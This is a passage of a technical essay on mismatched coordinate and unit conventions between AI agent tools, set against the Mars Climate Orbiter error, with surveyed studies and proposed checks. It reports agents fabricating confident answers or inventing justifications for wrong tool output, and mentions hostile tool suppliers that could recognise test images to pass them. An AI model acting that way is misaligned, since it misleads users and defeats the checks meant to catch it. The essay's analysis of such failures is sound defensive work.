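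Resizing can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude's coordinates refer to the image after the service has resized it. The service shrinks a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819 for models on the standard resolution tier and leaves it at full size for models on the high-resolution tier. A right edge at 960 pixels in the original screenshot would be at 728 on the standard tier and 960 on the high-resolution tier.

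On the standard tier, the service shrinks an image if either side exceeds 1,568 pixels or if the image needs more than 1,568 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels is within the first limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 by 1307. According to Anthropic, overlooking the token limit is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates.

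An upgrade can also break a conversion that used to be correct. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the maximum length of an image's longer side to 2,576 pixels. Suppose a developer had written a bridging script for an earlier model that multiplied coordinates by 1920/1456, or about 1.32. With the new model, the coordinates would already be in the original pixels, and the script would enlarge them anyway:

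```
Correct box from the new model   480, 270,  960,  810
After the old conversion         633, 356, 1266, 1068
```

Anthropic warns that changing tiers can "quietly" bring resizing back. It offers a setting that rejects oversized images with an error instead of shrinking them, but developers have to turn it on for each image.

The orbiter's navigators did not face this problem, because the thruster file used the same wrong unit from April to September.

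### The language model as interpreter

JPL's navigation software read every thruster figure in the same way, and nothing in the orbiter's software could have corrected a mismatch that no programmer had foreseen. A language model can use other information to interpret a tool's output, so it could sometimes make such a correction. It might look up the tool's documentation, work out that a coordinate of 1400 cannot be on a scale of 0 to 1000, or see in the photograph that the box is around a shop door, and then convert the box's coordinates.

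The same flexibility lets a model introduce errors. tianpan.co's *The Tool Schema You Changed Without Telling the Agent* describes a schema as having two readers, the developer's code and the language model, which receives the schema in its prompt. In its example, a team renames `user_id` to `customer_id`. The developers' code stops compiling until they fix it, but the model keeps sending the old name in some calls. The post offers no measurements, but the idea of two readers is useful for coordinates because a description can affect the model without affecting the code.

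Improving a tool's description can introduce a unit error. Suppose a detector returns box coordinates in thousandths of the image's dimensions, and a bridging script correctly converts them to pixels. Someone then adds the scale to the detector's description. The model reads it and converts the box to pixels before passing it to the script, which converts it again. In a photograph 1920 pixels wide, a car that spans pixels 480 to 960 horizontally would get a box from 922 to 1843, although each conversion is correct on its own.

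Documentation can also mislead a careful reader. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives an image limit of 1.15 megapixels for Claude 4.6 models. At that limit, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot would shrink to about 1430 by 804, not 1456 by 819. If both pages describe the same models, an agent that relied on the megapixel figure could click up to 35 pixels too far right.

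When the detector is a vision-language model, its coordinate convention may vary. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked 12 models for the positions of small objects. Gemini 3.8, with reasoning turned on, switched between pixels and a relative scale of 0 to 1000 from one image to the next. Gemini 4 also mixed the two, and 14 of 94 answers contained values above 1000, so those were presumably in pixels. Others may have been too, since a pixel answer with every value below 1000 looks the same as one on the relative scale. Several models used the relative scale even when the prompt asked for pixels.

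No fixed conversion can correct the output of a tool that changes units between calls. If SM_FORCES had switched units from one firing to the next, engineers could not have repaired its file by multiplying every value by 4.45.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may handle the same box differently on different runs. An occasional error is harder to catch in testing than one that happens every time. For example, if an agent converted a box correctly 90% of the time, a developer who tested it five times would have a 59% chance of seeing no failure (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

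Not every bad box comes from a misread convention. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on 9,630 questions about finding regions in medical images, none of which specified a coordinate space. The paper scored the same answers first as pixels and then on a scale of 0 to 1000 to see whether this omission explained the model's low scores. For the smallest version with reasoning turned on, the average IoU rose only from 4.52% to 4.55%. The best result from any version was 13.30%, while models trained for the task scored above 72%. An agent that assumed a misread convention and converted these boxes would have gained almost nothing.

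### Tools from hostile suppliers

The orbiter's error was an honest mistake, since Lockheed Martin and JPL both wanted the spacecraft to reach Mars safely. The supplier of an agent's tool may not share the user's goals, and may even want to mislead the user. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations warns that "An untrusted server can lie". It adds that people routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the combination as well as on each tool.

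A schema cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberately misleading value. A misplaced bounding box contains the same four numbers whether a programmer confused two scales or a supplier chose the numbers on purpose, and a validator can check only those numbers.

An honest mistake in a tool's output usually follows a rule, such as a constant factor or swapped axes, so a few tests with known answers can reveal it and a single conversion may fix it. A dishonest supplier need not follow any rule, so good test results are weaker evidence that the tool will be correct in later use. A field naming the coordinate system would not help much either, because the supplier would write both the label and the value.

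For firm guarantees, the post recommends controls such as sandboxing, which limits what a program can reach. Sandboxing can protect a user's files, but it does not test whether a box is in the right place. To check that, the agent needs evidence that the supplier does not control. The navigators would have had such evidence if they had compared the thruster file with the spacecraft's own figures.

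## Whether the receiving program or model notices

A program or model can detect a wrong convention only if the error changes something it can also measure another way. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had a second measurement, Doppler tracking, but it was barely sensitive to thrust in the direction that mattered. For boxes and masks, the second measurement is usually the photograph, and in some photographs a misreading can't be detected.

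### Test images on which the error has no effect

If a segmenter reads 0-to-1000 coordinates as pixels, the mistake has no effect in a 1000 by 1000 image. Along a 1024-pixel side, the coordinates are off by about 2.4%, and along a 1920-pixel side they are off by a factor of 1.92.

The table gives the resulting IoU for two boxes in square images. The large box runs from 250 to 750 on both axes. The small one runs from 900 to 950, near the bottom right corner.

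| Side of the image | Large central box | Small corner box |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1024 pixels | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 1920 pixels | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The shift grows with distance from the top left corner, so an error of 2.4% moves the small box's far edges by about 23 pixels, nearly half its width. A developer who tested only the large box at 1024 pixels would probably attribute the difference to an imprecise detector. The large box would pass the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 on images up to about 1,200 pixels a side.

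Swapping the axes leaves a box unchanged if it is symmetric about the image's diagonal, and boxes that are nearly symmetric also pass. A box 500 units wide and 400 high in the centre of a square image has an IoU of 0.67 with its swapped version.

A pipeline could therefore have both faults and still handle a centred object in a 1000 by 1000 image correctly, so passing this test is no evidence that its conventions match.

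### Asking the same model again

Running the detector again does not give an independent measurement. If it finds the car both times, the two boxes will agree, and the segmenter will misread both. The orbiter's acceptance test had this weakness because the hand calculation contained the same mistake as the program.

Repeating a query is an unreliable way to catch even ordinary detection errors. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find objects from descriptions, then asked again with the input altered in seven ways, in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection...*. In four Qwen models, between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place every time. Many wrong boxes also look sensible. Of those on the wrong object, 72.6% covered another object that annotators had marked in the picture.

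Cui and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. It compares the box the model writes with a rough box extracted from its internal state just before it answers. With a fifth of the answers sent for review, adding this comparison raised the share of wrong-object errors caught from 50.5% to 60.7%. But both boxes come from the same model and use the same coordinate convention, so the check would not catch a correct box that a segmenter is about to misread.

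Using a different model should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on visual tasks that call for intuition. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

### Experiments with faulty tools

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models notice when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer. They gave five models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator made three types of error. If the right answer was 25, it might replace a digit (21), change the magnitude (205) or reverse the sign (−25).

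The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, it got 46% of the problems right, and a warning that the tool could be wrong raised this to 81%. In an easier version, the models only had to accept or reject each output, and half the outputs were correct, so guessing would have scored 50%. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% correctly. The weakest model, Command-R, scored 62%.

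Errors are relatively easy to notice in arithmetic because a model can do the calculation itself and compare the answers. The models were better at spotting errors in problems they could solve, and they rejected far fewer wrong answers when the correct answer was above a million.

In the study's other experiment, which used images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject the output of two tools from a simulated household robot, an object detector and an action planner. The detector might, for example, label a tomato as an apple. The models' best F1 scores, which here balance missed errors against false alarms, were 69 when judging the detector and 65 when judging the planner.

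More recent models still react much more often to error messages than to wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into text-based tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

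Even the 58.8% figure overstates how often the models noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault. Some of those reports were reasonable, since the simulated tools also produce genuine warnings. Still, the wrong value seems to have raised the reporting rate by only about 32 percentage points.

Kraishan also told two of the models to check every result, but this made no difference. A warning helped a great deal in the calculator experiment, probably because a model can redo a sum but cannot work out what a stranger's account balance should be. Versions of the models that reason before answering detected slightly fewer faults than the ordinary versions. All six models are smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, which may do better.

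Two other recent studies found that agents accepted bad data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. The agents went wrong when they first received the faulty data, before any retry, and the type of fault mattered more than the choice of model.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gave false results to agents that analyse data. The agents completed 92% to 99% of tasks when the results were correct, and this rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when they were false. Some faults swapped labels, so that every amount was right but belonged to the wrong entity, and recalculating the totals would not reveal the error. Giving an editor a well-formed mask of the cyclist instead of the car is a similar error. Automatic checks have similar trouble. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) caught 83% of faults in structured values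 but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

### When the model can see the photograph

Unlike these text agents, a vision agent can compare a tool's output with the image, but it does not always use this advantage. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen3-VL agent on photographs of objects that were clearly present, along with a false report that a detector had found none. The probability the model gave that the object was visible fell from 0.993 with a correct report to 0.142 with the false one. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised this only to 0.461.

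Real tool errors did less damage in the same study. When the agent had the right answer before a tool gave a wrong output, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That rate is rough, because another model judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of the labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases. Many of the wrong outputs may also have had little relevance to the question.

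The closest experiment to a misread box tests models that answer questions about fine detail by asking a tool to enlarge part of the image. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaced every such crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture, which is what a tool would return if it misread the coordinates. These are the results on V*, a benchmark of small details in large photographs.

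| Model | Accuracy, correct crops | Accuracy, misplaced crops | Runs that hit the call limit, misplaced crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did as well with the wrong crops as with the correct ones, so they were apparently answering from the original image and making little use of what the tool returned. This protected them from the error but also meant they would never report it.

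Mini-o3 and the Qwen models did use the crops. They often wrote in their reasoning that a crop did not match the request, then kept requesting new ones until they ran out of calls. Retrying makes sense for a temporary fault, but a mismatch in conventions affects every call. Like JPL's navigators, the models detected a discrepancy but did not find its cause. Running out of calls is at least a visible failure, but it does not explain the whole drop in accuracy, which stayed well below normal when Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the call limit.

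Agents can notice valid but wrong outputs and recover. *ToolVision* (2026) describes an agent that guessed coordinates for three crops and misplaced them all. It received no error message, but it saw from the returned images that the crops were wrong and switched to a detector that could search for "text on the screen". The detector found the right place in one step.

Prompting also seems to matter more here than it did in the text experiment. *FaithEyes* (2026) notes that an agent normally receives a crop without any indication of whether it is useful. When the researchers added a judgement of each image's usefulness, DeepEyes and Thyme became more accurate on most benchmarks.

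### Rejecting correct data

A model can also reject good data as wrong. *Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in a system that answers questions about the layout of a scene. One agent uses vision tools to calculate positions and directions, and a second agent selects the relevant results and answers the question.

In the documented case, the first agent correctly reported that an object lay to the south, within 15 degrees. The second agent then worked out the direction from the coordinates itself. It wrongly concluded that two directions were aligned because both had a positive x-component. If x points east, northeast and southeast both have a positive x-component, yet they are at right angles. The second agent then overrode the correct result, chose option A, and made up a reason to reject option C, the right answer.

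It is not clear how common this is. Guo and colleagues examined half of the system's failures on one benchmark and attributed 21.4% to logical errors by the second agent, which include this case and other mistakes. Errors by the first agent caused 55.9%, so faulty data was the more frequent problem.

*OpenVLHarness* (2026) classifies the failures of vision agents. One category covers correct and usable output that the model ignored or contradicted. Another covers correct information in a form the model could not use, such as "uninterpreted coordinates". If an agent misread a bounding box's coordinate convention, the failure might fit either category, because the agent might reject the box as wrong or fail to make sense of it.

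Warnings can make false rejections more common. In the calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues, warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes had the same effect, because a model miscopied the problem and then attributed the resulting mismatch to the calculator.

False alarms matter most when tool errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tool outputs are wrong, and an agent reports problems at the rates that Kraishan measured:

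```
Wrong outputs flagged      50 × 0.588  =   29
Correct outputs flagged   950 × 0.268  =  255

Share of flags that are right   29 / (29 + 255) = 10%
```

The calculation is pessimistic, because some of the reports on fault-free runs were about genuine warnings. But an agent that acted on every suspicion could easily convert more correct boxes than incorrect ones.

### Drawing the box on the image

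The obvious remedy is for the agent to draw the box or mask on the photograph and look at the result. Unlike JPL's navigators, who could not see where the orbiter was, an agent can often look at the object it is working on. On Anthropic's standard tier, a screenshot that the service has reduced to 1456 by 819 pixels uses only 1,560 visual tokens. If the user asked for a car and the rectangle was around a shop door, a person would see the mistake at once.

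Drawing the box on the image exposes a unit mismatch only if the drawing script interprets the coordinates the same way the receiving program does. Suppose the script correctly converts the detector's coordinates from thousandths to pixels and draws a rectangle around the car. The segmenter may still treat the unconverted numbers as pixels and select the door. Inspecting the segmenter's mask is safer because it shows which region the segmenter used.

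A drawing of a mask shows that the mask covers the car, but not whether the editor will repaint the car or preserve it, because that depends on the editor's polarity rule. The edited photograph would show which one happened. Checking the result afterward works when the agent can discard a bad edit and start again, but not when it has already clicked a button that sends a payment.

Some researchers have already used or proposed this kind of inspection. Guo and colleagues suggest a separate agent that would draw boxes and directions on the original images and check them against the question, but they leave it to future work. In *CoT Referring* (2025), a Qwen model drew boxes around objects, and GPT-4o answered yes or no to whether each was right. The researchers chose GPT-4o because, of the models they tried, it was the best at checking boxes, though not at placing them precisely. This suggests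 that a model may be able to recognise a bad box even if it can't draw a good one, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o was wrong.

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, tested whether a model can tell when a box is wrong. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a box, look at it drawn in red on the photograph, and correct it. They then asked the model whether each red box was right. Its confidence had a correlation of only about 0.22 with the box's IoU, a measure of overlap with the correct box. On average it gave a probability of about 0.40 that a box was right, even though most of them were.

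In a further test, they changed only the box in the drawing and let the model revise its answer once. The table gives the revised box's average IoU with the true box for each of the two ways they trained the model.

| Box in the drawing | Supervised training | With added reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| The correct box | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| A wrong box, mirrored through the centre | 0.55 | 0.61 |

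Showing the model a correct box hardly improved its results, and showing it a wrong box made them worse, although the model did not copy the wrong box. Tripathy and Krishnan conclude that the model responds to the presence of a drawn box, not its position. Before training, asking the model to revise its boxes in this way cut its accuracy from 79.6% to 17.0%.

These results come from one small model checking its own work, so a larger, separate model might do much better. Many convention errors are also easier to see than the errors in this test, since they can put the box on a different part of the street. But in one of the paper's examples, the model was about 95% confident in a box around a prominent motorcycle when the description referred to a different one, parked in front of a truck. A misread box that landed on another parked car could pass in the same way, especially if the question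 was only whether the box contained a car.

The best current models see far better than this, but not reliably enough to trust every inspection. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, their average fell to 85.8%.

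In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Telling an agent to think harder about a drawing may therefore achieve little. The benchmark was built from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so models should fail less often on ordinary pictures. However, perception also caused 53% of the failures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Its perception errors include mistakes about scale, geometry and alignment, which an agent must judge correctly to tell whether a rectangle fits an object.

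Most misreadings in large photographs are large errors, and inspection therefore seems worth the small effort it takes to catch them. It is a poor way to catch a 2.4% shift, which even a person might overlook.

### When there is no picture to inspect

Drawing a result on the image cannot reveal an error in physical scale. A photograph of a toy car close to the camera can look the same as one of a real car further away, and the mathematics of projection shows why. A point's horizontal distance from the centre of the image depends on its sideways position X divided by its depth Z. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels:

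```
distance from centre = 1000 × X / Z

X = 0.20, Z = 1.00     1000 × 0.20 / 1.00 = 200 pixels
X = 0.89, Z = 4.45     1000 × 0.89 / 4.45 = 200 pixels
```

The second point is 4.45 times as far away in both directions, the same factor as in the orbiter's error, but it falls on the same pixel. If a program multiplied a whole scene by 4.45, including the camera positions, every drawn box would still fit its object.

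The problem can arise in practice because some tools do not measure in metres. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the system rescales each scene to fit a ball with a radius of 1. A distance of 0.5 is then 2 metres if the ball's real radius is 4 metres, and 10 metres if it is 20 metres. A program that took the 0.5 to be metres would be wrong in both scenes, by different factors. It would still correctly answer whether the table was south of the chair, because rescaling does not change directions.

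Comparisons also hide scale errors. In an example from *ToolVision*, an agent must decide which of two objects is closer. A tool reports that a window is 2.71 metres away and a shelving unit is 1.57 metres away, so the agent picks the shelves. If those figures were really in feet, the shelves would still be closer, so the agent would answer correctly without knowing the unit. The mistake would matter only if someone asked how far away the shelves were.

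An object of known size can supply the missing measurement. If a program returns a height of 9 metres for an ordinary door, a model with some general knowledge should flag the figure as implausible. But a lesion in a medical scan has no standard size, and its outline would still fit the image if the pixel spacing were wrong.

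## Declaring, testing and enforcing conventions

A wrong pixel spacing can't be seen in a drawing, so someone has to prevent it or catch it another way. The simplest remedy is to write the convention next to the value. Stronger remedies make software compare conventions, or test whether a tool follows the convention it declares. Mars Climate Orbiter needed a stronger remedy, because its interface specification called for newton-seconds but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds.

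### Writing the convention next to the value

Tiwari and colleagues propose three new fields for MCP schemas: `semantic_role`, `modality` (the kind of data, such as an image) and `coordinate_system`. They suggest role names such as `object_mask` and `saliency_map`, but no list of coordinate systems. With these fields, a detector's result might look like this:

```json
{
  "box": [250, 250, 750, 500],
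  "semantic_role": "object_box",
  "modality": "image",
  "coordinate_system": "thousandths_y_first"
}
```

In the street photograph example, the agent could use this to convert the box before calling the segmenter. A role field could also stop the agent from passing a saliency map to an editor that needs a mask of the car. Both safeguards depend on software that checks the sender's declarations against the receiver's requirements.

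Adding a keyword to a schema does not create that software. Under the draft standard by Dusseault and colleagues, a program that does not recognise a keyword treats it as an annotation, which is information that accompanies valid data but does not affect whether the data is valid. If a tool's author added `coordinate_system` to a schema, existing validators would still accept the same boxes.

A current proposal for units has the same limit. Vasters (2026), in *JSON Structure*, defines a `unit` keyword for numbers, as part of a schema language separate from JSON Schema. The thruster file's impulse field could have looked like this:

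```json
{ "type": "number", "unit": "N*s" }
```

A figure in pound-force seconds would still pass, because the draft describes units as "purely metadata" that do not affect basic validation. Programs that support the keyword must use it when they interpret or convert a number. This would help if the receiver expected a different unit from the one declared, but not if the sender declared one unit and wrote the figure in another.

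The draft also has a `currency` keyword, which would distinguish yen from dollars in the insurance claim. But the keyword gives only the currency, so a refund of 4200 marked `USD` could still be in dollars or cents. The draft's list of common units doesn't include pixels, and no keyword covers an image's origin or axis order. The draft expires on December 11, 2026, unless a new version replaces it.

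Robotics has used coordinate labels for years. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of robotics software, many messages have a header with a timestamp and a `frame_id`, which names the coordinate frame of the values. The tf2 library uses these names to convert positions between frames and raises an error if it does not recognize a frame.

The ROS transform library, tf2, can catch an unknown frame label but not a false one. By ROS convention, the frame of a robot's body has x pointing forward and z pointing up, while a camera's optical frame has z pointing forward and y pointing down. An object two metres straight ahead of the camera is at (0, 0, 2) in the optical frame. If a program labels that position with a body frame, tf2 will convert it without reporting an error, and the robot will reach for something two metres above the camera.

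Nobody on the orbiter project was responsible for comparing the label with the data. NASA's Board noted that the project's operations office had no mission assurance manager, who could have made sure the thruster file met the specification.

A label in a tool's schema applies to every call, so it would be wrong part of the time for a model like Gemini 3.8 that switches scales. Labeling each message separately would let the label vary, but the code that writes it would need a way to determine which scale the model had just used.

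### Types that carry a unit or a frame

A programmer can go further and make the convention part of a value's type. A type checker then refuses to pass a box in one convention to a function that requires another, and it can do so before the program runs. In this pseudocode, the photograph is 1920 by 1080 pixels and the detector uses Gemini's convention:

```
type ThousandthsBox = (top, left, bottom, right)
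type PixelBox       = (left, top, right, bottom)

detect(photo, word)   returns a ThousandthsBox
segment(photo, box)   requires a PixelBox

box  = detect(street, "car")        # (250, 250, 750, 500)
mask = segment(street, box)         # ERROR: expected a PixelBox

fixed = to_pixels(box, street)      # (480, 270, 960, 810)
mask  = segment(street, fixed)      # accepted
```

The type checker rejects the first call to `segment` because the types have different names. The programmer has to call `to_pixels`, which is also the natural place to test the conversion.

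The protection depends on the person who attaches the type. Suppose the detector's developer believes that the model returns pixels:

```
detect(photo, word) returns a PixelBox:
    numbers = ask_model(photo, word)    # 250, 250, 750, 500
    return PixelBox(numbers)            # accepted, but wrong
```

Every later step now passes the type check, but the segmenter processes the wrong rectangle. The type also makes the mistake harder to suspect, because a programmer who sees `PixelBox` has less reason to check.

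Unit types would have caught the orbiter's error only if the program that wrote the file had used them. If the programmers had given the results of the thruster manufacturer's English-unit equations a pound-force type, the compiler would have rejected code that wrote them to a newton-second field. Types in JPL's software alone would not have caught the error, because that software would have read plain numbers from the file and marked them as newton-seconds, as the specification required.

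A type must also include the convention it is meant to enforce. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the data company Bauplan that checks tables against declared types while someone writes the code, while the system plans a job, and while the job runs. If a program changes a ticket class from the number 1 to the word "First", the system can catch it. But in the paper's example, a fare has the type `Float64` and its currency, British pounds, appears only in a documentation string, so fares in dollars would pass all three checks.

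Image libraries already have partial versions of such types. For example, Torchvision's bounding boxes store their coordinate format and the size of their image. But a function that expects an ordinary array can still accept one of these boxes and ignore the extra information.

When an agent's language model reads a box from one tool's reply and copies the numbers into the next call, any type the box had is lost. The program can avoid this by keeping the box in memory and giving the model only a name for it, such as `box_17`. Tiwari and colleagues propose something similar, a `visual_memory` that stores results with their versions and meanings. The program could then also refuse to use a box from the original photograph on a cropped copy, though it would usually have to make that check while running.

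### Tests with known answers

A test can catch a false label if the tester knows the right answer independently. The easiest way to know it is to draw the test image with a program. For example, the program could draw a red rectangle at (960, 120, 1280, 360) on a plain grey image 1600 pixels wide and 1200 high. Any reasonable detector should find the rectangle, so a bad result probably comes from the conventions. A detector with Gemini's convention should return [100, 600, 300, 800].

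The table compares this image with a poor test image, a 1000 by 1000 square whose object spans 250 to 750 on both axes. Each cell shows the IoU between the misread box and the true box.

| Misreading | Off-centre, 1600 × 1200 | Centred, 1000 × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousandths, y first, read as pixels, x first | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Right scale, axes swapped | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Right order, thousandths read as pixels | 0.00 | 1.00 |
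| Corners read as corner plus size | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Corner plus size read as centre plus size | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pixels of a half-size copy read as original pixels | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The off-centre image exposes all six misreadings, because it avoids the symmetrical position, square shape and 1000-pixel sides that can hide them.

The expected answer has to come from the drawing program, not from a conversion function that the pipeline also uses. Otherwise the expected answer and the pipeline's output could share a mistake, as in the orbiter's acceptance test.

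Real photographs rarely come with exact coordinates, but a tester can still predict how the answer should change. If someone mirrors a photograph from left to right, a box should move sideways and stay at the same height. This is what happens to the red rectangle when the receiver reads it correctly, and when it swaps the axes:

```
                             left    top   right   bottom
Correct, original             960    120    1280      360
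Correct, mirrored             320    120     640      360

Axes swapped, original        160    720     480      960
Axes swapped, mirrored        160    240     480      480
```

If the axes are swapped, mirroring the image moves the box 480 pixels up, so the tester can see that something is wrong without knowing where the object is. The same test exposes a scale error, because a box on the wrong scale does not land at the mirrored position.

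Cropping tests whether the tools use the same version of the image. If a program removes 300 pixels from the left, the rectangle's left edge should move from 960 to 660. An agent that reuses the old box will leave the edge at 960, and the old box's IoU with the correct box will be about 0.03.

Converting a box to another format and back is the weakest of these tests. It catches two conversions that do not match, such as one that writes a corner and another that reads a centre. It misses an error that both conversions share. Here, both use the image's height for a horizontal coordinate:

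```
Left edge, in thousandths     600
To pixels, wrongly            600 × 1200 / 1000 = 720   (should be 960)
Back to thousandths           720 × 1000 / 1200 = 600
```

The final number matches the original, although the pixel value is 240 too small.

None of this would expose a mask with reversed polarity. If an editor repaints everything except the car, mirroring the photograph only mirrors the wrong edit. A tester can catch the error by counting the pixels that change. The red rectangle covers 4% of its image, so an edit that alters 96% has used the mask backwards. To catch a saliency map used as an object mask, the tester needs to request an edit to an object that stands out less than something near it, such as a dull grey car beside a cyclist in a yellow jacket.

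These tests suit tools that agents find at run time. A developer can choose one convention as a reference and test each tool's conversion to or from it, so ten detectors and ten segmenters need 20 tests instead of one for each of the 100 detector-segmenter pairs. The agent could repeat a tool's test at the start of each session, in case the tool's supplier has replaced the model.

A pass is weaker evidence when the tool is inconsistent. If an agent mishandles one box in ten, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A hostile supplier could also recognise the test image and answer it correctly, so it would be better to draw a new one each time.

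### Searching code for missing checks

Shao and colleagues, whose collection of 335 failures covers agents that operate screens, also built MALVAGUARD to find such faults before release. It is a static checker, so it examines code without running it. It searches for places where an agent's code calls a model, reads the screen or performs an action, then checks for the safeguard that should accompany each one. For example, code that clicks a button should then confirm that the page changed. If MALVAGUARD finds no safeguard nearby, it reports a possible defect and suggests what kind of check to add.

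The team tested MALVAGUARD on 20 applications outside the original collection, in which they had confirmed 112 defects. It reported 150 defects, of which 86 were real and 64 were false alarms. Its precision (the share of its reports that were right) was 57.3%, and its recall (the share of real defects that it found) was 76.8%. There were about three false alarms per application. A developer could probably review those in an afternoon, and would have to do so only when the code changed.

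MALVAGUARD found all the parameter semantics errors, which include the altered scroll distance, but was less successful with target grounding errors, which include mismatched coordinate conventions. Shao and colleagues explain that the missing safeguards for target grounding errors may involve several components or conventions from other files, but MALVAGUARD mostly searches one function and its helpers.

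The orbiter's error was of this harder kind because nothing in SM_FORCES looked wrong until someone compared it with a document and another organisation's software. A static checker also cannot examine a detector whose code is on someone else's server.

### Enforcing a format or a specification

Stricter schemas catch a different set of mistakes, and the pilot by Sigdel and Baral gives reason for caution about the result. They gave a small language model the same information about its tools as either ordinary prose or JSON Schema, and counted the bad calls in each run.

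| Average per run | Prose | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the schema | 5.39 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when the tool ran | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Valid calls that did not suit the task | 0.93 | 3.03 |

If no call is counted twice, the total barely changes, from 6.86 to 6.75. The schemas seem to have replaced calls the software rejected with accepted calls that were no more useful. More detailed error messages changed none of these figures. A more capable model might behave quite differently, but fewer format errors after adding a schema do not necessarily mean that the agent is making fewer mistakes.

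Jabour and Ivanov (2026), in *Spec2Vision*, measured the gap between a program that runs and one that meets its specification. They had the language model Gemma 4 write complete programs for 17 vision tasks, such as detection, segmentation and depth estimation. An evaluator then tested whether each program met its task's requirements for files, outputs and metrics. Each set-up had 85 runs.

| Set-up | Programs that ran | Programs that passed evaluation |
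|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief task description | 85 | 17 |
| One agent, full specification | 85 | 35 |
| Spec2Vision | 82 | 81 |
| Spec2Vision without early checks | 82 | 39 |
| Spec2Vision without structural repair | 55 | 55 |

With a brief description, all 85 programs ran but only 17 passed, and only 6 also passed a stricter check for generic or placeholder output. All five lane detection programs, for instance, ran but produced generic outputs or metrics instead of the outline of each lane and lane-specific scores.

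With the full specification, twice as many programs passed, but 50 still failed. Spec2Vision turns the specification into an explicit list of files and interfaces, checks each program against that list, and allows up to two rounds of repair before the main tests.

The screening may do less for conventions than the drop from 81 to 39 suggests. Of the 46 failures without it, 39 involved placeholder or mock code. Catching such code is useful, but it is a different task from catching a box in the wrong units. The study also used only one model and measured compliance with the specification, not the quality of the vision results. Jabour and Ivanov acknowledge that a benchmark built around specifications may favour a system that is also built around them.

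### Choosing the reference frame before calculating

An agent can also get a convention wrong before it calls any tool, by misunderstanding the question. *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues, addresses this by splitting the work into two stages. In one example, a user states that a fireplace faces north and asks which way a painting faces. The model must first write down the reference frame (the direction of the fireplace is north) and the objective (the direction of the painting). It can then call tools and calculate, but it may not change the frame.

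They tested this on MMSI-Bench, a set of four-choice questions about scenes in several images, with a Qwen3-VL model.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.6% |
| Model with tools | 40.1% |
| The same, with a reminder to attend to the frame and objective | 41.9% |
| Model states the frame and objective first | 47.6% |
| A person states the frame and objective first | 49.5% |

A reminder in the prompt added less than two points, while requiring an explicit frame added 7.5. This is better evidence for declaring conventions than the audit, because little else changed in this comparison.

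It also describes a failure caused by a wrong declaration. The question used "down" to mean the direction of gravity in a view from above, but the model took it to mean the camera's downward direction. Every later calculation used that frame, so the answer was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

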